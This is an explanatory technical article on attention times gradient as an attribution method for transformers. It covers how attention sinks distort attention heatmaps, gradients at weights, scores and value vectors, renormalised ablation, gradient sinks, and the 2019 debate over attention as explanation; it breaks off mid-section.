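# Attention times gradient as an attribution method, and the attention-sink problem

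## Why a token can receive attention without mattering

Attention times gradient is a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention mechanism computes weights for how much information each token takes from each of the others. In many language models, a few tokens known as attention sinks receive most of the attention but seem to add little to the output. This can mislead the many people who read attention weights, which are easy to extract and plot, as a record of which words a model relied on. Multiplying each weight by a gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to that weight, is a way to discount the sinks with little computation.

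### Inside an attention head

A transformer stores each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head moves information between these vectors. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce the token's query, key and value vectors. The queries and keys determine how much attention tokens give one another. A token's value vector is the information it passes to tokens that attend to it.

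For a token at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *j*: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, added this division because plain dot products worked less well when *d* was large. The outcome is the pre-softmax score, *s*. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, *a*, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Every weight therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one token gives out in one head sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up:

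$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The table below shows these steps for an invented attention head and one token that can attend to three tokens. Each value vector has a single entry to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token attended to | Pre-softmax score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
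|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The head's output is 0.43. The first token receives 80% of the attention but supplies only 19% of the output, because its value is small. The second receives 15% and supplies 70%. In a real head the value vectors have many entries, so their directions matter too, and two vectors that point opposite ways partly cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) expresses a token's contribution to the output as the product of three factors, of which a plot of attention weights shows only the first: the token's attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and how closely the value vector's direction matches the output's.

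A transformer is a stack of layers, each with many attention heads running in parallel. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the heads as independent and additive. Each head multiplies its weighted sum by its own output matrix and adds the result to the token's residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. Each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately.

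Models that generate text also use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its single weight is always 1. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to.

### How large the sinks are

An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention almost regardless of content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add that the essential property of a sink is the mismatch between the attention it receives and what it contributes. In practice, researchers often check only the attention. One common rule calls a token a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average token's by some large factor, such as 1,000. This rule finds candidates but doesn't test whether they contribute anything.

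Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured the effect in GPT2-Medium, a language model with 350 million parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. The first token received 52% of all attention. It was also the most attended token in 76% of query-head pairs (one token distributing its attention in one head). GPT-2 models add no special token at the start of a text, so the first token was just the word or fragment that opened the page. In Llama models, which do add one, the first token was the most attended in up to 98% of pairs.

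Sinks also occur beyond the first position. Su and colleagues list the markers [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT, an older model for classifying and labelling text, as well as strong delimiters in text generators and patches of plain background in image models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of a token's position from that of its identity. With no end-of-sequence marker in the text, a sink formed at the first position. When the experimenters inserted the marker elsewhere, the strongest sink moved to it in 88 to 95% of evaluations of the standard models.

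GPT2-Medium dates from 2019, and some newer designs have much weaker sinks. The best-known change is gated attention, in which the model computes a factor from its input that can scale down a head's output. In the same experiments, gating cut the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 and left its location largely unchanged. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a larger difference, with a sink score of about 81 for a standard model and 0.8 for one with gated attention. The two results are compatible because that score counts heads whose attention to the first token passes a threshold of 0.4. A head whose attention weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 drops out of the count, even though its attention to the first token has only fallen fourfold.

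A sink can receive most of a head's attention and still add little to its output because its value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink position is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains, the triangle inequality means that a weighted sum of vectors can be no longer than the weighted sum of their lengths. A head that puts most of its weight on a very short vector therefore has a short output, and the residual stream passes through the layer almost unchanged. Why models form sinks is a separate question, related to the softmax requirement that attention weights sum to one even when no relevant token is available.

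### What a heatmap of such a model shows

The usual picture of attention is a heatmap with one row for each attending token, one column for each token it can attend to, and brighter cells for larger weights. Kaul and colleagues drew one for GPT2-Medium on a single text, averaged over all heads and layers, and its first column is bright from top to bottom. Taken at face value, this would mean that the first token dominates the processing of every later token, whatever the text is about.

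The bright column also makes differences among the other tokens hard to see. If a token at position 1,000 gives 52% of its attention to the first token, the other 999 share the remaining 48%, about 0.05% each. The first token's weight is then roughly a thousand times the average of the others. On an ordinary colour scale, a token with ten times that average looks as dark as its neighbours.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted attention weights and contributions for two randomly chosen heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The first token received most of the attention but contributed very little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports measurements on models that read images along with text. In most of the models that had sinks among their image tokens, the sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention inside the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the head's output.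 But in Gemma-4, an open model from Google, tokens with the same attention pattern had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied the dominant share, so attention weights alone can't distinguish the two cases.

By the later layers, a token's vector already holds information that earlier heads moved in from other positions. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpreting language models, therefore warns that an attention map from one layer does not trace the flow from input to output. A large weight on the fifth position in layer 20 is a weight on whatever has accumulated there, which may have little to do with the fifth word.

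### Attribution and the gradient

People who read a heatmap usually want an attribution, which is a score for each input token that measures how much it contributed to a given output. The output has to be a single number, which for a language model is typically the probability of one particular next word or the raw score from which the model computes that probability.

Many attribution methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity inside the model changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. If the gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight is 3, raising that weight from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the output by about 0.03. A negative gradient means that more attention to that token would lower the output. *Grad-SAM* (2022), a method for explaining text classifiers, therefore keeps only the attention weights whose gradient is positive.

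Unlike the attention weight, the gradient depends on the value vector the weight multiplies, the head's output matrix and everything later layers do with the result. It also takes little computation, because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every attention weight in the model. Removing heads one at a time to measure their effects would take a separate computation for each of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images.

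A gradient alone doesn't measure how much attention a token received. A token with a weight of almost zero can have a large gradient, which only means that the output would change if the model attended to it more. Attention times gradient multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used this product to rank the inputs of text classifiers, so that an input ranked highly only if both its weight and its gradient were high. The product should give sinks a low score, because a token that receives high attention but has no effect on the output should have a gradient near zero. More recently, *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a method for showing which parts of an image led to each word of a caption, builds its maps from attention gradients to avoid sinks.

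### Testing a score by removal

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model used. Serrano and Smith make clear that faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model was right, so a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. An explanation can also look sensible to a person without being faithful. The usual test is to remove tokens and measure how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing high-scoring tokens should change the output more than removing low-scoring ones.

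Cunningham and Muça Cirone run this test in both directions, measuring the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Comprehensiveness is the change after removing the highest-scoring tokens, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after removing the lowest-scoring tokens, and should be small. Their main comparison leaves sink tokens in place, because deleting them damages the scores of attention-based methods out of proportion to any meaning the tokens carry. This is reasonable for a study of meaningful words, but the main comparison therefore does not show how well a method scores the sinks themselves.

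Removing a token can also mean two different things inside an attention head. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model that controls robots, uses both. Ablation with renormalisation sets the token's attention weight to zero and scales up the others so that they again sum to 1. The simplest way to do this is to set the token's pre-softmax score to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives it zero weight and renormalises the rest. Ablation without renormalisation removes the token's contribution but leaves the other weights unchanged. Replacing the token's value vector with zeros has this effect on the head's output.

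Serrano and Smith renormalised the remaining attention weights after removing a token. They reasoned that otherwise the attention layer's output would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the model's behaviour might then be unrepresentative. But renormalising also increases the weights of all the other tokens, so the test no longer isolates the effect of the removed one.

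For most tokens, it makes little difference whether the remaining weights are renormalised. Removing a token with a weight of 0.05 and renormalising raises the other weights by about 5%. With a sink, the difference can be very large. In the three-token head above, ablating the first token without renormalisation lowers the output from 0.43 to 0.35. With renormalisation, the remaining weights rise fivefold, to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 1.75. The first token added only 0.08 to the output directly, but its large weight kept the other two weights small. A score near zero for that token is therefore about right for ablation without renormalisation, but badly wrong for ablation with it.

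## What the product measures, with a worked example

Attention times gradient estimates how much removing a token's contribution to a head would lower the output if the other attention weights stayed the same. This follows from the formula for a head's output, which also explains why a sink can have a product of zero even though blocking attention to it would greatly change the output.

### The gradient at an attention weight

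Let *L* be the number to explain, such as the raw score for one next word. A head's output at position *i* is *o<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of *L* with respect to *o<sub>i</sub>*. This gradient is a vector the same length as *o<sub>i</sub>*, and it reflects how the rest of the model uses the head's output.

Suppose one attention weight, *a<sub>ij</sub>*, rises by a small amount δ while the other weights and all the value vectors stay the same. The head's output then changes by δ times *v<sub>j</sub>*. The change in *L* is the dot product of *g<sub>i</sub>* with this vector, or δ(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*). Dividing by δ gives the gradient at the weight:

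$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this result for the training loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. The algebra is the same, but the sign has the opposite meaning, because a positive gradient of the loss means that more attention to the token would make the prediction worse.

Multiplying by the attention weight gives the product. It can also be written with the lengths of the two vectors and the angle θ between them:

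$$a_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j) = a_{ij}\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

A token's product can therefore vanish in three ways: its attention weight is small, its value vector is short, or its value vector is at a right angle to the gradient. A sink has a large weight, so only the last two can apply to it. They differ in how far the result generalises. A sink with a very short value vector has a small product whatever the output in question. A sink with a long value vector at a right angle to *g<sub>i</sub>* has no effect on this particular output, but *g<sub>i</sub>* is different for another next word, and the product may then be large. (If *g<sub>i</sub>* itself is zero, the head's output at that position has no effect on *L* to first order, and all the products there are zero.)

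*LeGrad*, a paper that introduces a method for explaining image models, reports an example of high attention with little gradient. Some image models have register tokens, which stabilise the model's internal computations. These tokens often receive large attention weights, but the gradients at those weights are close to zero.

The product also gives a first-order estimate of how removing a token would change *L*. The estimate is the gradient times the change in the weight. Ablation without renormalisation sets the weight to zero, a change of −*a<sub>ij</sub>*, so the predicted change in *L* is minus the product. The calculation is exact for the head's own output, because removing the token subtracts exactly *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*. The error comes from the rest of the model, where the slope *g<sub>i</sub>* may change as the head's output changes.

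Adding up the products of all the tokens that position *i* attends to gives a simple total:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j) = g_i \cdot \sum_j a_{ij}v_j = g_i \cdot o_i$$

Researchers had used this total to compare whole heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) multiplies each head's output by a factor and measures how sensitive the loss is to that factor. When the factor has its normal value of 1, the gradient with respect to it is *g<sub>i</sub>* · *o<sub>i</sub>*, summed over positions. One forward and one backward pass give this gradient for every head, and the paper used the results to choose the order in which to remove heads. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) later scored the individual links between pairs of tokens, and found that removing heads according to those scores worked about as well.

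The products in a layer add up to the model's whole output only in a very simple model. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, built one with three tokens, three single-head attention layers, and no feed-forward layers, normalisation or biases. They treated the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention layer unchanged, as an extra attention weight of 1 from each token to itself. The model's output was 0.0955, and the products in each layer summed to the same number. In the last layer, the three products that matter are about 0.057, 0.022 and 0.016. The residual connection contributes 0.038 of the first product, so the attention weights alone would have accounted for only 0.057 of the output. Real transformers also have non-linear parts, and for these Cui and Fan call gradient-weighted attention a linear approximation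 with errors.

### A sink with a product of zero

Suppose *L* is the raw score for the next word "Paris", and a head attends to three tokens: a sink, "France" and "Texas". The sink has 90% of the attention and a value vector that does not affect *L*. More attention to "France" would raise *L*, and more attention to "Texas" would lower it. The last two columns of the table show how ablating each token in turn changes the total, *g<sub>i</sub>* · *o<sub>i</sub>*. The numbers are invented, and *g<sub>i</sub>* stays fixed throughout.

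| Token | Attention weight | Gradient at the weight | Product | Total after ablation without renormalisation | Total after ablation with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| "France" | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.022 |
| "Texas" | 0.02 | −1 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.163 |

Before any ablation, the total is 0 + 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.14. Ablating the sink without renormalisation leaves the total at 0.14, consistent with the sink's product of zero. With renormalisation, the weights of "France" and "Texas" rise to 0.8 and 0.2, and the total becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, ten times as large. Ablating "France" or "Texas" instead gives almost the same total with or without renormalisation.

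The factor of ten depends only on the sink's weight. The other tokens hold 10% of the attention between them, and renormalising without the sink scales this up to 100%. It would double their weights if the sink's weight were 0.5, and multiply them by 100 if it were 0.99.

The sink's product is exactly zero here because its value vector has no effect on *L*. If it had even a slight effect, with a gradient of −0.1 at the sink's weight (a tenth the size of the one for "Texas"), the sink's product would be 0.90 × −0.1 = −0.09 and the total would fall to 0.05. The sink would then have the most negative product of the three, more than four times that of "Texas", though some methods would hide this by setting negative products to zero. Ablating the sink without renormalisation would restore the total to 0.14. With renormalisation, the total would again be 1.4, because only "France" and "Texas" would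 remain.

So the product discounts a sink only to the extent that the sink's value vector is short or points in an irrelevant direction. The large attention weight multiplies whatever effect is left. This correctly measures what the sink adds to the output, but it makes the sink's score sensitive to small differences in its value vector.

### The gradient at the pre-softmax score

The gradient at the attention weight describes a change that the softmax doesn't allow. In the model, one weight cannot rise while the others stay the same, because they have to sum to 1. What the model can vary freely is the pre-softmax score, *s<sub>ij</sub>*. If that score rises by a small amount δ, the token's own weight rises by δ*a<sub>ij</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>ij</sub>*), and every other weight *a<sub>ik</sub>* falls by δ*a<sub>ik</sub>a<sub>ij</sub>*. Multiplying each of these changes by the gradient at the corresponding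 weight and adding them up gives the gradient at the score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j - g_i \cdot o_i)$$

This is the product minus the token's attention weight times the total of all the products. For the sink in the table it is 0.90 × (0 − 0.14) = −0.126. For "France" it is about 0.149 and for "Texas" about −0.023. These values always sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

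The two gradients differ at the sink because the weight gradient holds the other weights fixed, while the score gradient holds the other scores fixed. Increasing the sink's weight alone doesn't change the output, so the weight gradient there is zero. But raising its score reduces the attention on "France" and "Texas", which together contribute 0.14. If the sink's score rises by 0.1, its weight goes from 0.900 to 0.909, the other two weights shrink by nearly 9%, and the total falls from 0.140 to 0.128. The score gradient predicts a fall of 0.0126, close to the actual 0.0121.

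Agarwal and colleagues describe the gradient at the score as a comparison with an average. That average, *g<sub>i</sub>* · *o<sub>i</sub>*, is the mean of the gradients at the attention weights, with each token weighted by its attention. During training, a token's score rises if attending to it helps more than this average and falls if it helps less. The sink's contribution is zero and the average is positive, so the sink's score gradient is negative.

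The comparison with the average also makes the score gradient independent of an arbitrary choice that affects the product. Adding the same vector *u* to every value vector in a head and subtracting *u* from the head's output does not change the model's behaviour, because the weights sum to 1. But it raises the gradient at every weight by *g<sub>i</sub>* · *u*, while the score gradients stay the same. If *g<sub>i</sub>* · *u* is 1, the products in the example become 0.90 for the sink, 0.24 for "France" and 0 for "Texas", and the sink goes from contributing nothing to contributing the most. Some models, including GPT-2, have a learned bias that adds a constant vector to a head's value vectors. The claim that a sink contributes nothing therefore assumes that a value vector of zero is the right baseline.

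### From the score gradient to the effect of removal

The score gradient has the right sign for ablation with renormalisation, but the wrong size. It is −0.126 for the sink, whereas removing the sink raises the total by 1.26. To see where the missing factor of ten comes from, consider the head's output without token *j*. The remaining contributions are *o<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, and renormalising divides them by 1 − *a<sub>ij</sub>*. Subtracting the original output gives the change:

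$$\Delta o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}}\,(o_i - v_j)$$

The dot product of this with *g<sub>i</sub>* is minus the score gradient, divided by 1 − *a<sub>ij</sub>*. For the sink, that is 0.126 ÷ 0.1 = 1.26. The score gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the score, after which a token with 90% of the attention still keeps most of it. Dividing by 1 − *a<sub>ij</sub>* corrects for reducing that attention all the way to zero.

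Wahba and colleagues use this formula in WISH to rank the attention heads of models that caption images. For each word of a caption, they estimate how much the word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to the image tokens that support it. They keep only the heads with the largest estimates, such as 71 of 1,024 for the word "sheep" in one caption. They then draw each chosen head's map using the positive gradients at the attention weights. So the method accounts for renormalisation when it selects heads, but not when it highlights parts of the image.

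One can also recover the effect from the gradients at the weights by using all of them. *AtP* (2024), a method for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, recomputes the softmax after a change and multiplies the actual differences in attention weight by the gradients at those weights. Removing the sink changes the weights by −0.90, +0.72 and +0.18. Multiplying these differences by their gradients of 0, 2 and −1 and adding the results gives 1.26. The product for the sink misses this effect because it includes only the sink's own term, which is zero.

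The same formula appears in research on reducing the memory that text generators need. A generator stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and on long texts this cache can take up more memory than the model. Deleting tokens from the cache saves space. The softmax then runs over the remaining tokens, so each deletion is an ablation with renormalisation. *CAOTE* (2025) scores each token by the resulting change in the head's output, and its worked example shows that taking value vectors into account can change which token to delete. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by the length of Δ*o<sub>i</sub>*, and *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) ranks them by the length of Δ*o<sub>i</sub>* after it is multiplied by the head's output matrix.

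Go and Park observe that sinks tend to rank high on the deletion score because they receive so much attention. Their software therefore needs no separate rule to protect sinks from deletion. A sink can have a product near zero and still be among the last tokens to delete from memory. Both results are correct because the product measures what the token supplies, while the deletion score measures what happens to the head without it.

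Products are also easier to combine, because the predicted effect of removing several tokens without renormalisation is the sum of their products. With renormalisation, the effects interact. In the example, removing the sink alone raises the total by 1.26 and removing "Texas" alone raises it by 0.023, but removing both puts all the attention on "France" and raises the total by 1.86. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best set of tokens to delete is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The interaction matters much less for tokens with little attention. When Zhang and colleagues tried every combination in small groups of such tokens, choosing tokens by their separate effects gave a median change at most 1.16 times the smallest possible.

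*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of an image region by ablating it with renormalisation in every layer and head, then recording how much less likely the model's words become. An attribution method based on the product can fail this kind of faithfulness test at a sink simply because it estimates the effect of removal without renormalisation.

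However, the score gradient cannot always replace the product. If several tokens carry the same information, removing one shifts attention to the others and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the score gradient can then be close to zero even where the gradient at the weight is large.

### The gradient at the value vector

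The attention weight and the score each belong to one pair of tokens, but a value vector serves every token that attends to it. If *v<sub>j</sub>* changes slightly, the head's output at each position *i* changes by *a<sub>ij</sub>* times as much. The gradient at the value vector therefore adds up the gradients from all of those positions, each scaled by its attention weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\,g_i$$

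Taking the dot product with *v<sub>j</sub>* gives a direct link to attention times gradient:

$$v_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the token's products over all the positions that attend to it. We can therefore compute this sum in a head from the token's value vector and the gradient with respect to that vector, without storing the full table of attention weights. This is convenient with fast attention software, which avoids storing that table.

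A sink can have a large gradient at its value vector and still have a product of zero. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give 90% of their attention to the sink, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is (1, 0) at each of these positions. The gradient at the sink's value vector is then (900, 0). If the value vector is (0, 0.5), it is perpendicular to this gradient, so all the sink's products are zero. An ordinary token that receives 0.1% of the attention from each position has a gradient of (1, 0), but if its value vector is (2, 0), its products sum to 2.

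The large gradient means that *L* would respond strongly to a change in the sink's value vector. Changing the vector from (0, 0.5) to (0.01, 0.5) would raise *L* by 9, because 1,000 positions would each receive 90% of the change. The large gradient doesn't mean that the present vector contributes anything. A sink's summed product can also be large even when its value vector is short. With a value vector of (0.01, 0), the product is only 0.009 at each position, but the 1,000 products add up to 9.

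The number of positions that contribute depends on *L*. If *L* is the training loss, which covers predictions throughout a text, almost every position contributes. If *L* is the score for a single next word, only the final position affects it in the last layer, so the sum has only one nonzero term. In earlier layers, other positions contribute too, because later layers can pass on what those positions have collected.

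During training, if all the tokens a head attends to are equally useful, the score gradients are zero, but the gradients at the value vectors need not be. This fits the results of Agarwal and colleagues, in which attention weights tend to settle early in training while value vectors continue to change, a pattern Oursland (2025) highlights in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*.

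### Gradient sinks and massive activations

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that this build-up of gradients occurs in language models and may explain another oddity of sink tokens. They measure the gradient of the training loss at each token's input to an attention layer, after the preceding normalisation step. A token's gradient-sink ratio is the length of its gradient divided by the average length for the other early tokens (in the experiments, the rest of the first 32). The token counts as a gradient sink if the ratio reaches a chosen threshold above 1. They mostly report the ratio itself, because a meaningful threshold may depend on the model and the layer.

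They trained Llama-style models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, and also examined four existing models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. In all of them, the first token had the largest gradient. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. For the four existing models, the gradients come from a fresh batch of text, not from the original training.

A token's query, key and value all come from the same input, so the researchers also measured the gradient through each separately. The value gradient had the largest spike at the first token, followed by the key gradient. The query gradient was much flatter and was exactly zero at the first token, because that token's only attention weight is 1 whatever its query is.

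Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the value gradient that grows with attention. If the gradients coming back from later positions have the same average, the expected squared length of a token's value gradient is at least the squared length of that average times the square of the total attention the token receives. If one token receives 100 times as much attention as another, its minimum is therefore 10,000 times as high for the squared length, or 100 times as high for the length itself. If the gradients from different positions average to zero, the minimum is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee a spike.

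The study's main proposal concerns massive activations, the extremely large entries in a token's hidden state that usually occur at sinks. In most current language models, each layer first normalises its input with RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies the entries by learned factors. Making a vector 100 times longer therefore leaves the attention layer's input almost unchanged, so it is hard to see why training would produce such large vectors.

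Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the backward pass. Because RMSNorm divides by the size of the vector, the gradient that passes back through it shrinks in roughly the same proportion. In symbols, if *x* is the token's vector, *y* the normalised vector and γ the learned factors, then:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \right\rVert \le \frac{\max_k |\gamma_k|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \right\rVert$$

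On this account, sinks cause gradients to build up at one token, and this leads the model to learn a very large vector for that token, which weakens the gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Consistent with this account, measurements showed that attention layers amplified gradients most at tokens with massive activations, and that RMSNorm weakened them most at the same tokens. The size of the gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across the attention layer.

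These measurements show only that the two effects coincide, so Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with a change to the model called V-scale. If massive activations serve to weaken gradients, then weakening the gradients by other means should make the activations smaller and leave the sinks in place. V-scale multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

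The constant *C* is learned for each head and starts near the typical squared length of a value vector. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sinks, shrink further. The gradient through short vectors also shrinks. For a value vector a tenth of the typical length, only about 1% of the gradient perpendicular to the vector and about 3% of the gradient along it pass through.

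In the model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient-sink ratio from about 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the massive activations shrank markedly. The same happened at 1 billion parameters. Since V-scale also changes the value vectors, the researchers trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and it kept substantial sinks. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because an account based only on the forward pass doesn't obviously explain why changing only the gradients would have this effect.

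Removing the massive activations did little harm to the model. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without. V-scale helped when the researchers stored activations as 8-bit numbers with one fixed range for all tokens, a scheme that a few huge values can ruin. On a test of finding one fact among several in a long text, accuracy fell from 65% to 3% in the standard model, but only from 72% to 56% with V-scale.

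*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) agrees that sinks and massive activations are separable, but gives a different reason why they usually occur together. It argues that RMSNorm turns a token with massive activations into a nearly constant vector, which gives attention a stable target. This helps sinks to form, though models can form them in other ways when this mechanism is unavailable. The two explanations are compatible, since a large vector could both attract attention in the forward pass and weaken gradients in the backward pass. The V-scale results show that changing the gradients is enough to suppress massive activations in Llama-style models of up to 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts or vision models, and they do not rule out that the training data, the optimiser or numerical precision also contribute.

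## The first experiments, on text classifiers and BERT's separator token

In June 2019, a few months into a dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions, two studies used gradients to check what the weights meant. Serrano and Smith tested attention times gradient as a way to rank the inputs of text classifiers. *What Does BERT Look At?*, by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, used the gradient alone to investigate why BERT attends so much to a separator token.

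### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace started the dispute in February 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the network's vectors, one for each word, and a final layer turned this average into a prediction.

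Neither expectation held up well. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The tau between the attention weights and the gradients at the input words averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts from sports newsgroups. Both figures were about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately. Changing the weights also made little difference to the prediction in many cases. In one negative review, the word "waste" had high attention, but a set of weights that favoured "was" led to practically the same prediction.

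One possible reason is that the vectors were too similar. When the vectors in a weighted average are nearly identical, changing the weights barely changes the average. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a position paper on the dispute, cites measurements of this similarity in recurrent networks.

Jain and Wallace also used a different gradient from the one in attention times gradient. They took the gradient with respect to each input word and held the attention weights fixed. Their results are evidence against reading importance from attention weights alone, but the study didn't test whether multiplying the weights by their own gradients would help.

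Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied in August with two objections. First, a model learns to compute its attention weights together with all its other parts, so replacing those weights by hand, separately for each text, reveals little about the trained model. Second, the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number will naturally give the same result for many sets of attention weights.

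They also proposed their own tests, including one in which they trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On two news datasets, these models did almost as well as the originals. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.960 against 0.964 and 0.934 against 0.942. Attention was hardly needed for these datasets, so they could not be used to settle the question. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

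In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models to make the same predictions as an original model with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. They then gave different sets of attention weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word on its own. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore held some information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

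Bastings and Filippova thought that most of this effort was misplaced. They argued that if a developer wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction, methods designed for that purpose are a better choice than attention. Such methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step, and the vectors at that step may already mix information from several words. Many of these methods also take little computation, needing only one forward and one backward pass.

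They also distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, how much the input contributed. A gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives a measure of saliency. Attention times gradient applies the same idea to the attention weight. It only partly meets their demand, because the gradient covers everything between the attention layer and the output but nothing before that layer.

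The dispute never clearly ended. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still considered it unlikely to be resolved soon.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith asked a narrower question than Jain and Wallace. They tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors by their importance to the rest of the model, setting aside how the original words had produced those vectors.

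They used four datasets. One consisted of questions from Yahoo Answers, which the models sorted into ten topics. The others were reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, for which the models predicted the rating, with ten classes for IMDB and five for the other two. They trained six models on each dataset, 24 in all. Three had one attention layer over all the words of a document, and three were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words in each sentence and a second over the sentences. In each group of three, one model had a recurrent encoder, which can mix information from the entire sequence into each vector. Another had a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only the two neighbours on each side, and the third had no encoder.

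The first experiment removed either the item with the highest attention weight or a random one, then renormalised the remaining weights. Removing the most attended item usually had the larger effect, but the effect was often small. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, 84 to 90% of documents kept the same classification in both cases, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

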